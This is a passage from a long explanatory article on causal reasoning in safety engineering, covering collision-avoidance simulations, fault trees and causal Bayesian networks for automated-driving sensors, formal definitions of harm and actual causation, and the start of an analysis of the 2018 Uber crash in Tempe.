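Monotonicity fails here, though only slightly when both pilots follow TCAS's instructions. When one pilot ignores them, unresolved near-collisions rise about fourfold and induced ones about fourteenfold. TCAS tells one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, so if the crew told to descend climbs instead, the other crew can bring the aircraft together by following its own instruction. Something similar contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. Espindle and colleagues note that TCAS did not reverse its first instruction there, and that a reversal might have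 prompted the crews to avoid the accident. Version 7.1 of TCAS was meant partly to correct this.

They also paired the old version with the new one. With both pilots responding, the upgrade would prevent about 12 near-collisions per billion flight hours that the old version allowed and introduce fewer than one that the old version avoided. Comparing the two risk ratios, 1.61 and 1.59 per cent, would have shown only the small net gain.

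Even with pairing, the results depend on the simulated traffic. Earlier simulations used a European traffic model and a version of TCAS with only some of the same changes. Their risk ratio with one unresponsive pilot was 20.2 per cent, about twice the American figure. Espindle and colleagues attribute much of the difference to vertical manoeuvres, which make it harder for TCAS to predict an aircraft's altitude. Between 60 and 75 per cent of aircraft in the American encounters were flying level, compared with 35 to 55 per cent in the European ones.

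Recorded traffic can also be misleading, because some pilots were already following TCAS instructions, and their radar tracks do not show where they would have flown otherwise. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, removed the effect of these instructions before building its newer traffic model. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) then compared TCAS with a successor, ACAS Xa, on the same encounters. Without either system, there were 3,835 near-collisions. With perfect sensors, TCAS left about 4.9 per cent of that number and ACAS Xa between 3.7 and 4.2 per cent.

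ACAS Xa nevertheless did worse than TCAS between roughly 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a system. The paired runs showed that it left about as many near-collisions unresolved but induced more. In several of the worst cases, one aircraft was chasing another vertically, and ACAS Xa gave a level-off instruction that required crossing the other aircraft's altitude. Because the added risk was very small compared with the overall gain, EUROCONTROL recommended accepting the system in Europe while looking for ways to reduce the induced risk. The risk ratio would have revealed the problem in that altitude band, but engineers could tell which encounters to examine because the unresolved and induced near-collisions were counted separately.

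### The causal hierarchy theorem

The gap between rates and counterfactuals also exists outside aviation. In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one of the three rungs of Pearl's ladder is not enough to answer every question on the next. For example, even perfect experiments do not settle every counterfactual.

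"Almost every" here means that exceptions exist, but a model picked at random would have zero probability of being one. Researchers say that the hierarchy "collapses" in these exceptional models. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives the example of a fully deterministic model, in which experiments reveal the counterfactuals too. If nothing varies except the system, a run with the system shows exactly what would have happened in the run without it, had the system been present. Engineers create this situation on purpose when they replay an encounter with the same stored random numbers. Extreme results can also determine particular counterfactuals. If the system in the invented example had left no near-collisions, a would have to be 0, and the system would have prevented all 10 and induced none.

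The theorem means that answering a counterfactual question requires something besides the rates, such as a physical equation, a simulator or an assumption like monotonicity. Anyone who uses the answer in a safety case also has to justify that addition.

### Necessity and sufficiency

After a near-collision with TCAS switched on, an investigator may ask how likely it is that the aircraft would have stayed apart without it. Pearl calls this the probability of necessity. If X is the supposed cause and Y the effect, it is

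PN = P(Y would not have occurred without X | X and Y both occurred)

The probability of sufficiency starts from cases in which neither occurred:

PS = P(Y would have occurred with X | neither X nor Y occurred)

In the invented example, if the system is treated as the possible cause of near-collisions, PN is the share of near-collisions with the system that it induced, (2 − a)/2. Since a can be anything from 0 to 2, PN can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. PS is the share of the 990 encounters safe without the system that become near-collisions with it, (2 − a)/990, which is at most about 0.2 per cent. The system could therefore be necessary for every near-collision that occurs with it, yet almost never be sufficient to cause one.

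The general limits follow from the same table. Let p₁ be the rate of the effect with the cause and p₀ the rate without it, both measured in a randomised trial. Then

max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ PS ≤ min(1, p₁/(1 − p₀))

If the cause never prevents the effect, the lower limits are the exact values. For the shuttle's headlights, the supposed cause of a miss is the current, dimmer light, with p₁ = 0.10 and p₀ = 0.06. The lower limit for PN is 0.04/0.10, or 40 per cent, and the upper limit is 100 per cent. This is the range given earlier for the pedestrian at dusk.

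Paired runs give a single figure instead of the range. In Espindle and colleagues' results, TCAS was necessary for about 19 per cent of the near-collisions that occurred with it when both pilots followed instructions (0.31 out of 1.59), and for 44 per cent when one pilot did not. These are averages over many encounters. For a particular near-collision, the investigator would have to include the flight paths and the pilots' actions in the evidence, as in the first step of the braking calculation. The probability could be much higher or lower than the average.

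### When does a system harm someone?

The distinction between prevented and induced accidents also underlies a formal definition of harm. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. A second treatment cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The survival rates are equal, but the first treatment kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have lived without it.

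Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as how much better off the person would have been under a default action, averaged over what might have happened. They count cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default as zero harm and total them separately as benefit. If we score survival as 1 and death as 0, the first treatment has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. They prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in average outcome between the action and the default. This difference is 0.3 for both treatments, so we cannot distinguish them by comparing averages.

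Someone who wants to avoid harm can give it extra weight by subtracting λ times the harm from the average outcome, where λ is a positive number. This can mean accepting more accidents. Suppose that, of 10 near-collisions, one system prevents 8.5 and induces none, while another prevents 9.5 and induces 0.5. The second leaves 1 near-collision instead of 1.5, but anyone who sets λ above 1 would choose the first. Doctors can choose the harmless treatment without lowering survival, but a regulator who chose the first system would have to justify the additional near-collisions.

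The result also depends on the default, and there is no agreed way to choose it. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when the question is whether a medicine did harm, and standard clinical practice when it is whether a doctor was negligent. For the shuttle, the default might be no transport, the old minibus or a careful driver. An injury that the minibus would also have caused counts as a harm if the default is no transport, but not if the default is the minibus.

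*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, instead compares the outcome with a default level of well-being, which need not be the result of any particular default action. In its example, an autonomous car carrying its owner comes upon a stationary car on a motorway and steers into the safety fence, injuring the owner. Driving straight on would have injured the owner more severely, so compared with that action the car did no harm. The owner objects that a warning would have given a human driver the chance to swerve round the obstacle. The paper also requires that the car's action, rather than some better alternative, caused the worse outcome. The injury may well put the owner below the default level, but the owner still has to show that a better alternative existed. Richens and colleagues keep the default action. They argue that the standard counterexamples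 to such comparisons are the same puzzles that arise in defining the cause of a single event, and that a formal causal analysis can resolve them.

The choice of comparison also affects the assessment of drones. One industry standard requires a drone's avoidance system to achieve a risk ratio of 0.30 or less, compared with no avoidance at all, when it meets a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. In *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023) simulated two human pilots looking out for each other and found ratios from 0.004 to 0.24, depending mainly on visibility. A drone that only just met the standard would have more near-collisions than those pilots. But a small drone is much less likely to hit the other aircraft during a near-collision, and after allowing for this, Underhill and colleagues concluded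 that the standard was at least as safe as current practice. They also thought their simulated pilots were better than real ones.

Whatever the baseline, a lower injury total can conceal a change in who gets hurt. Suppose minibuses injure 10 people a year in the town centre and shuttles would injure 2. Those 2 might be people whom the minibuses would have injured anyway, or they might be wheelchair users whom any driver would have seen but the shuttle's detector misses. In the second case, the shuttles prevent 10 injuries and cause 2. Nobody knows in advance who will be hurt, so everyone has reason to prefer the lower total, provided that the risk falls for everyone. If it rises for wheelchair users, they have good reason to object. The operator can check whether it does by comparing injury rates for wheelchair users alone, without working out what would have happened in any single case.

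## How are causal models built into hazard analysis and safety arguments?

Engineers analysing a new vehicle have to build a causal model before they can do the calculations described so far. They often start with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it.

### How a fault tree works

For the shuttle, the top event might be "no braking for a person in the path". The engineer asks what could cause this and joins the answers with gates. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, as when either the sensors miss the person or the brakes fail. An AND gate means that all of the causes must occur together, as when the camera and the lidar both miss the person. The engineer repeats the question for each cause until only base events remain, which the tree does not explain further. *Enhancing Uncertainty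 Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines a fault tree by a top event, a set of events, and a function that links each event to its causes through a gate.

The engineer multiplies the input probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate with input probabilities a and b, the result is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which for rare events is very nearly a + b. If the camera misses 1 person in 100, the lidar misses 1 in 50 and the brakes fail once in 100,000 uses, both sensors miss the same person once in 5,000 encounters, and the top event occurs about 21 times in 100,000. The tree also shows which improvements would help most. Halving the camera's misses would nearly halve the total, while perfect brakes would hardly change it.

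This arithmetic assumes that the base events are independent, that each event either happens or does not, and that the diagram is a tree, so that no cause acts through two branches. Traffic easily violates these assumptions, as Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's example of a self-parking car that might hit a pedestrian hidden behind an object shows. They divide the accident into the presence of the person, detection, braking and the collision itself, and list the conditions that matter for each. The car's speed appears under detection, braking and collision. Rain affects detection, and a wet surface affects braking. Driving fast in the rain therefore makes several failures more likely at the same time, and an engineer who multiplies their separate probabilities will underestimate the risk. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use the tree mainly to find the relevant conditions, which they then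 put into a Bayesian network.

### Failures with a common cause

Independence matters most where designers rely on spare components. Suppose the shuttle brakes when at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a person. If each misses a person with probability p, independently of the others, the vote fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.001, that is about 3 in a million. If 1 per cent of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, such as slush thrown over the front of the shuttle, this adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The vote then fails about four times as often as it would from independent failures alone. Better sensors make the shared cause relatively more important. If p fell to 0.0001 and the shared portion stayed at 1 per cent, independent failures would defeat the vote 0.03 times in a million and the shared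 cause once in a million.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW argued for the safety of a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The argument depends heavily on redundancy. In a simplified example, three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. A common Bayesian estimate of a miss probability is (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, a two-out-of-three vote misses a pedestrian about 11 times in a million. Reaching the same estimate by testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss, so knowledge of the design reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

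The saving comes entirely from assuming that the sensors fail independently. One sensor missed nobody in the 1,000 encounters, so all three never failed together. The same formula, applied directly to all three failing together, gives a probability of 1/1,002, about 90 times the estimate for the vote. An assessor who does not assume independence therefore has to treat the system as a sealed box again.

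Werling and colleagues make the assumption only as a first step, and they describe ways to support it. The three sensors work on different physical principles, and in their example, engineers train the software for each on separate data. They explain that this isn't enough, because radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. A backup can also be affected by the same conditions as the system it replaces. If the steering loses control on an icy road and the car tries to stop instead, the brakes have to work on the same ice. The paper therefore recommends estimating each sensor's performance separately for every type of scenario, and keeping in the model any factor that affects several sensors, even if its effect on each is weak.

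Measuring the remaining dependence is difficult because joint failures are rare. In the invented example above, the shared cause makes the vote fail once in 100,000 encounters, so observing even one such failure would take about as much testing as the redundancy was supposed to save. Engineers must therefore rely partly on knowledge of what could affect several sensors together, which they can record in a causal diagram.

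### A network in place of the tree

Gansch and colleagues compare a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network for a perception system with two sensors. They prefer to have experts draw the network's arrows but to estimate the probabilities from data, because experts are prone to bias when estimating probabilities. However, they invented the numbers in this example and in their luminance example.

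Sensor 1 misses more objects when they are small or hidden, and Sensor 2 misses more when they are far away or traffic is dense. The combined system usually misses an object only if both sensors do. The fault tree treats the four conditions as independent. The network adds arrows from object size and traffic density to occlusion, because small objects are easier to hide and dense traffic hides more objects. Dense traffic therefore affects Sensor 2 directly and Sensor 1 through occlusion.

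The network can also represent imperfect gates and conditions with several levels. In the fault tree, a failure is impossible without dense traffic, so removing dense traffic would eliminate every failure, whereas in the network it only divides the miss rate by about 3.6.

One way to rank the conditions is by how much the system's miss rate differs between cases with and without each of them. Safety engineers call this the Birnbaum importance. The table gives this difference in misses per million objects, first for the fault tree and then for the network. The last column gives the difference when an outside intervention sets the condition.

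| Condition | Fault tree | Network, as observed | Network, after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant object | 392 | 352 | 352 |
| Small object | 378 | 312 | 312 |
| Heavy occlusion | 336 | 439 | about 220 |
| Dense traffic | 294 | 335 | 335 |

Heavy occlusion has the strongest association with misses but the smallest causal effect. Heavily hidden objects are often small ones in dense traffic, and the system would miss many of those even if they weren't hidden. For the other three conditions, observing the condition and intervening to set it give the same probability of a miss, because no arrow in the diagram points to them. In a fault tree, observation and intervention always give the same probabilities, because independent base events rule out confounding. Engineers can therefore interpret a fault tree's importance figures causally if the base events really are independent.

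Gansch and colleagues propose two measures for networks in which it isn't. The relative causal effect compares a condition x with a harmless reference state:

P(miss | do(X = x)) / P(miss | do(X = reference))

It is 3.95 for heavy occlusion compared with none, and 9.64 for dense traffic compared with light. This measure takes no account of how common the condition is, so a dramatic but very rare condition can come out on top. The interventional risk reduction worth does take account of it, by dividing the present miss rate by the rate that would remain if the condition were always in its reference state:

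P(miss) / P(miss | do(X = reference))

For occlusion, this ratio is 1.97. The system misses about 186 objects per million and would miss about 95 if none were occluded. An engineer who looked only at the records of unoccluded objects would find about 75 misses per million and overestimate the benefit of eliminating occlusion, because those records contain fewer small objects and less dense traffic than usual.

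A third calculation measures the effect of traffic along each route through the diagram. Going from light to dense traffic adds about 347 misses per million. If dense traffic affected only Sensor 2, and occlusion stayed as it is in light traffic, the increase would be 286, or 82 per cent of the total. If it acted only through occlusion, the increase would be 8, or 2 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent or so occurs only when dense traffic acts through both routes at once, because the system rarely misses an object unless both sensors do. The figures for the separate routes are counterfactual, because traffic would have to be dense for one sensor and light for the other. To make this system safer in dense traffic, engineers should work on Sensor 2, since mounting Sensor 1 higher to see over parked cars would achieve little.

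The example also suggests when a simpler model is enough. If we take the two sensors' average miss rates from the network and treat their failures as independent, the combined system misses about 176 objects per million, compared with 186 in the full network. An engineer who only wants to know the current risk could accept that 6 per cent error. The ranking of possible improvements is much more sensitive to simplification, since ignoring the arrows that point to occlusion doubles its apparent importance.

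Not every Bayesian network is causal. Where Werling and colleagues have enough data, they describe quantities such as the car's speed and how far another vehicle intrudes into the car's lane by a joint distribution, which shows how they vary together but not which influences which. This is enough to estimate the risk in existing traffic. In a worked example, the estimated rate of severe injuries was too high, so they limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane. This limit is an intervention, and to predict its benefit they have to assume that other drivers intrude in the same way when the car is slower, which is an assumption the joint distribution does not contain.

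### Finding the arrows

Koopmann and colleagues propose a procedure for building such diagrams. It starts with a circumstance associated with dangerous traffic situations, such as low road friction or heavy rain, and a measure of the danger, such as braking distance. An analyst then has to answer four questions: whether the diagram explains how the circumstance arises, how strongly it affects the danger, how much of the measured danger it accounts for, and whether a proposed safety rule would reduce that danger.

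In their small example, heavy rain raises the probability of a long braking distance from 0.4 to 0.6. To find how much of the danger it accounts for, they compare the average danger φ with the average that would remain without heavy rain:

1 − E(φ | do(no heavy rain)) / E(φ)

The result is 0.14, so about 14 per cent of long braking distances would not occur if it never rained heavily. This is much smaller than the effect of heavy rain because most long braking distances in the example have other causes.

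To check whether a diagram is plausible, Koopmann and colleagues begin with the hypothesis that it does *not* explain the circumstance well enough, and reject this only if the model fits the data closely. The result depends on what is compared. They construct two models in which heavy rain has different causes but occurs equally often, and treat one as reality and the other as an expert's attempt to describe it. Comparing how often heavy rain occurs shows no discrepancy, so the wrong model passes. Comparing how the variables depend on one another gives a discrepancy of 0.014, and comparing the strength of the causal influences gives 0.018. Koopmann and colleagues leave the thresholds for an acceptable discrepancy to future research, and offer the measures as guidance for experts, who still have to decide whether the diagram is plausible.

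Experiments can show directly whether some arrows belong in a causal diagram. Werling and colleagues describe tests on a closed track, where engineers set the conditions. Their example examines four factors that might affect how far away a sensor detects a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane: the vehicle's sideways position, its angle, the speed of the approaching car and rain. If engineers start with every factor at its low level and raise one at a time, they find no significant effect of the angle after 100 runs. Testing all 16 combinations of low and high levels six times each takes only 96 runs and shows that the angle has a large effect.

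The difference comes from an interaction between angle and speed. Werling and colleagues generated the results from a formula in which the angle contributes −2a − 2as to the detection distance, where a is the angle and s is the speed, each coded as −1 when low and +1 when high. The two terms cancel at low speed and add up to −4a at high speed. The first set of tests changed the angle only at low speed, so more runs of the same kind would not have revealed the effect.

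Rules learned from data without such control can be implausible. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use decision trees, a simple form of machine learning, to refine the limits of the parking system's operational design domain from simulated drives. For heavy rain and speeds above about 57 km/h, with other conditions fixed, one pair of learned rules permits operation when visibility is below about 2.6 km and forbids it when visibility is better. Clearer air is unlikely to make a car more dangerous, so the few simulated drives behind these rules probably differed in some other way. A causal diagram would give an engineer a reason to question the rules before putting them into a safety case.

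### Causal claims in the safety case

In a safety case, a causal model can show which step in a chain of events each piece of evidence concerns. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sets out such a chain for learned components. Limitations in the training data or network design lead to an insufficiency in the trained model. A triggering condition exposes the insufficiency and produces an erroneous output. If later processing does not catch the error, the system does something unsafe.

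For the shuttle, the chain might begin with too few people in dark coats among the training images. The detector is then weak on dark coats, and a dark shopfront at dusk exposes the weakness. The detector misses a pedestrian in several successive frames. The tracking software can bridge a gap of only two or three frames, so it loses her, and the shuttle doesn't brake. In the safety case, the makers might claim to have broken any of three links in this chain, by adding enough pictures of dark coats, by making the detector's weak spots small, or by using a tracker that can bridge any gap likely to occur.

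Burton accordingly distinguishes three kinds of evidence, which come from measuring the failure rate of the whole system, examining insufficiencies in the trained model, and testing how well safeguards such as the tracker stop errors from becoming dangerous. He argues that the measured failure rate is seldom enough by itself. He defines acceptable safety as a minimum probability that the system meets its guarantees, with every possible input weighted by how often it occurs in service. Nobody knows these weights exactly for an open street, and failures are not spread evenly over the inputs. Knowing why and where the detector fails helps engineers choose test cases that will expose failures, and gives them better grounds for extending the results to untested cases.

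Burton's chain organises an argument but attaches no probabilities to its arrows. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou et al., 2026) proposes a more formal method. It builds on structural causal models to describe the conditions under which a system can operate safely, including the state of the system and its surroundings. The resulting models combine fixed logical rules, probabilities and causal dependencies in a form that a computer can check. They are intended to let engineers trace a hazard back to its causes, derive safety requirements from the hazard and pass these on to the relevant parts of the system. Engineers could then use the same model to monitor the system in operation. The paper's example is driving, but the method is meant for other fields too.

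The standards for road vehicles require less. According to Burton, ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, requires quantitative acceptance criteria and validation targets. Gansch and colleagues report that it recommends two methods for analysing causes: cause trees, an adapted form of fault tree, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding control actions that would be unsafe in a given context and the ways they could arise. The standard combines these methods with statistics on how often triggering conditions occur. Gansch and colleagues object that such methods often leave out complex relationships or the causal mechanism. In the sensor example, a cause tree with independent conditions would have no arrow from traffic to occlusion.

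Werling and colleagues find a different gap in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, neither of which explains how to derive a limit on missed pedestrians from a limit on injuries. For systems that do not rely on a human driver to watch the road, ISO 21448 suggests dividing a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but it is vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800, the industry's guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers the training data, tools and testing that come after that step, and assumes that the learned component already has a target, such as a maximum miss rate. Calculating that target from the injury limit requires a model of how a miss leads to an injury, including the chance that another sensor detects the pedestrian and the speed at which the vehicle would hit them.

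### Objections to the method

The most obvious objection is that experts may leave out an arrow, so that a precise figure such as 1.97 gives false confidence. Defenders can answer that a fault tree makes the same kind of assumption less visibly, since it leaves out every arrow between base events. Engineers can also test a causal diagram. For example, if it shows that two variables have no common cause and that neither influences the other, even indirectly, they should be statistically independent. Koopmann and colleagues point out that an analyst can often choose between several sets of variables to adjust for, all of which should give the same causal effect. If they give different answers in a simulator, the simulator probably has a fault.

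These checks can all miss a shared cause that nobody thought of and no sensor recorded, which is the kind that would defeat a two-out-of-three vote. Engineers can still calculate how large such a cause would have to be to change their conclusion. In the voting example, a shared cause behind only 0.3 per cent of each sensor's failures would double the voting system's failure rate.

The method also takes a lot of work. Koopmann and colleagues' diagram for low road friction has nearly 40 variables, even though it covers only one vehicle, with no roadworks and no other traffic that affects its behaviour. To estimate the effect of friction from ordinary driving data, an analyst would have to record nine further variables, including the temperature, pressure and type of the tyres. Adding other vehicles would create loops because drivers react to one another, and the diagram must not contain loops.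 Analysts can avoid them by giving each variable a separate copy for each moment, but this makes the diagram much larger.

Werling and colleagues' experience suggests that the effort can be manageable. A few factors usually explain most of the variation in a system's performance, and screening experiments can identify them. Engineers can begin with the most dangerous scenarios, reuse parts of a network from one scenario to the next, and keep crude but cautious assumptions where a better model would barely change the estimated risk. How much effort this saves depends on the setting, since a motorway traffic jam without rain or roadworks is far simpler than the shuttle's town centre on market day.

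There is little evidence that causal networks work on real systems. Gansch and colleagues used invented probabilities and name validation with real data as the next step. Koopmann and colleagues have not yet put numbers on their friction diagram. BMW's framework has the strongest practical record, because the company used it to develop a car system that regulators approved. But the published examples use simplified figures, and Werling and colleagues report only that the system is operating within expected norms in customer use. This shows that a manufacturer can carry out this kind of analysis and have its product approved, but not that the analysis predicts injuries correctly. To test the causal part more directly, a manufacturer could use the network to predict how much a software change will reduce missed detections, publish the prediction before the change, and compare it with fleet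 data afterwards.

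## How is the cause of a particular failure established?

After a collision, investigators look for the actual cause, which is what brought about this one event rather than what tends to bring about events of its type. Lawyers and accident investigators usually rely on the "but for" test, in which A caused B if B would not have happened without A.

The "but for" test works well for most failures, but it fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian, so the software never sends a braking command and the shuttle hits her. Mechanics then discover that a stuck brake valve would have blocked the command anyway. Fixing only the detector or only the valve would not have prevented the collision, so under the test neither the miss nor the valve caused it.

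### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more careful test in 2001, using structural causal models, and have revised it since. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version with three conditions:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the candidate would have prevented the outcome, if the analyst may freeze some other variables at the values they actually had.
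3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions. (Otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" could count as the cause of a fire.)

In symbols, the second condition holds for a candidate cause X = x and an outcome φ if there is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. The "but for" test is the special case in which W is empty.

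For the shuttle, let M = 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian, V = 1 if the valve is stuck, F = 1 if the valve blocks a braking command, and C = 1 if there is a collision. The software sends a command only if the detector finds her, so F is 1 only when V = 1 and M = 0. A collision follows if either M or F is 1. In this collision, M and V were 1, and F was 0 because no command reached the valve. If we freeze F at 0 and change M to 0, there is no collision, so the miss was an actual cause. If we change V to 0, the collision still happens whatever we freeze, because the detector still misses her, so the stuck valve was not a cause of this collision, although it was a dangerous fault.

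In Halpern's own example, which has the same structure, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and the first rock shatters it just before the second would have. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. Earlier versions of the definition count the lightning and the match each as a cause. The 2015 version counts the pair as the cause and each as a part of it, because both would have to change to prevent the fire.

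The answer also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If we leave F out of the shuttle model, the miss and the valve are indistinguishable, and under the definition the cause is the pair. Halpern considers this sensitivity a strength, since including a variable for the mechanism shows that the analyst cares how the event came about. But it also means that two investigators who agree on every fact can disagree about the cause because they drew different diagrams.

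Freezing F is also somewhat artificial, because it describes a shuttle whose stuck valve doesn't block the command. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, notes the same oddity in the rock example and mentions a variant that excludes unreasonable scenarios. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), philosophers and computer scientists have written dozens of papers trying to improve on the definition. That paper arrives at twelve formal definitions. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and tries only to show that this one is useful.

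### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no answer to whether A caused B with a number. A's degree of responsibility for B is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make B depend on A. If someone wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

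The same calculation applies to a shuttle that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a person. If the camera and the radar miss her but the lidar detects her, correcting either miss would have made the shuttle brake, so each miss has a degree of 1. If all three sensors miss her, correcting one miss would have made the shuttle brake only if another were also corrected, so each has a degree of 1/2.

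In Chockler and Halpern's terminology, blame also depends on what a person knew. It is the expected degree of responsibility over all the situations the person thought possible beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that in legal arguments, what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know.

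### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

An engineer may need to know more than the actual cause. In the example, a better detector alone would not have saved the pedestrian, because the valve was stuck. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two aims of failure analysis, reproducing a failure and avoiding it.

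One study uses a simulated car that has to steer along a track without hitting any obstacles. The method treats the car's controller, a neural network, as a black box and requires only that it can be run again. In the causal model of a crash, each obstacle is a variable that is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it is removed. The outcome is 1 if the car crashes in the same way as before.

A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal from the full track prevents the crash. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no obstacle can be left out. In one example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce this, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, even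 though those two would not cause it by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but only because it is the obstacle the car hits.

Engineers can hold a sufficient set fixed and vary everything else to generate more crashes of the same type, which is useful when failures are rare. A necessary set shows them what would have to change for the car to avoid the crash. This model has no intermediate variables like F to freeze, so a necessary explanation is the same as an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition.

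With 19 obstacles, there are more than 500,000 sets to consider. The algorithm narrows the search in four steps:

1. Remove random sets of obstacles, one set per simulation run, and record which removals change the outcome.
2. Discard any successful set that contains a smaller successful set. Score each obstacle as 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that includes it, which estimates its degree of responsibility.
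3. Starting with the full track, remove obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes.
4. Test subsets of the removed obstacles to eliminate any that are not needed.

This always finds a necessary explanation as long as the car would not crash on an empty track. Poor estimates in the second step only make the search slower.

Yaacov and colleagues tested the algorithm on twelve track designs in LiteRacer, a lightweight simulator, and three in the more realistic MetaDrive. For each design, they generated 100 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles, and they did not let the algorithm remove the obstacle the car hit. In every setting, the algorithm with 50 random removals in its first step needed fewer runs on average than an exhaustive search. The reduction ranged from about 5 per cent (324 runs instead of 340) to 78 per cent (97 instead of 447), and was generally smaller in MetaDrive.

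They then used necessary explanations to find a similar scene in which the car avoids the crash. They used a third of the simulation runs to find explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared this with random changes to the scene and with DeCaF, a method that learns a model of the car's behaviour from passing and failing runs and uses it to guide the search. With 400 runs per crash in LiteRacer, their method and random search always succeeded, while DeCaF sometimes failed. Finding such scenes was harder in MetaDrive. The table shows the share of crashes for which each method found a similar scene without a crash in 100 runs, averaged over the different numbers of obstacles.

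| MetaDrive track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 87% | 59% | 74% |
| Straight | 74% | 27% | 38% |
| Mixed | 80% | 54% | 60% |

On the curved track, the advantage of Yaacov and colleagues' method over random search shrinks with more runs. With 300 runs, the success rates there were 92 per cent for necessary explanations and 85 per cent for random search. With 400 runs, the method still had the highest success rate in every MetaDrive setting. It also found scenes closer to the original crash than either random search or DeCaF did in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. It took about as long as random search, and DeCaF took longer.

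The method cannot yet explain a crash on a real street. Its obstacles stand still and do not affect one another, whereas pedestrians and drivers react. The definition of a necessary explanation also counts a crash into a different obstacle as a changed outcome, so "avoiding the failure" means avoiding only the original crash. An engineer cannot remove parked vans from a street, and while the result can show which arrangement of objects the controller handles badly, it cannot show what is wrong inside the controller.

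Other tools look for causes that engineers can fix more directly. Yaacov and colleagues cite one by Fang, Tang and Liu (2026), which searches for configuration errors behind failures of driving systems. It infers a causal diagram from data, so a mistake in the diagram could point engineers to the wrong setting. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) asks instead whether an autonomous agent's harmful behaviour was intentional. Cano Córdoba proposes measures of how much influence the agent had over the outcome and how far its behaviour was directed towards that outcome, and generates counterfactual variations of the recorded event to strengthen the evidence.

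### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

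The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted that she was crossing. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to prevent needless hard stops. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if this could still avoid the collision. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

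The table applies the "but for" test to the main factors, using the NTSB's evidence.

| Factor | Would she have survived without it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was looking at a phone | Probably | An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and respond |
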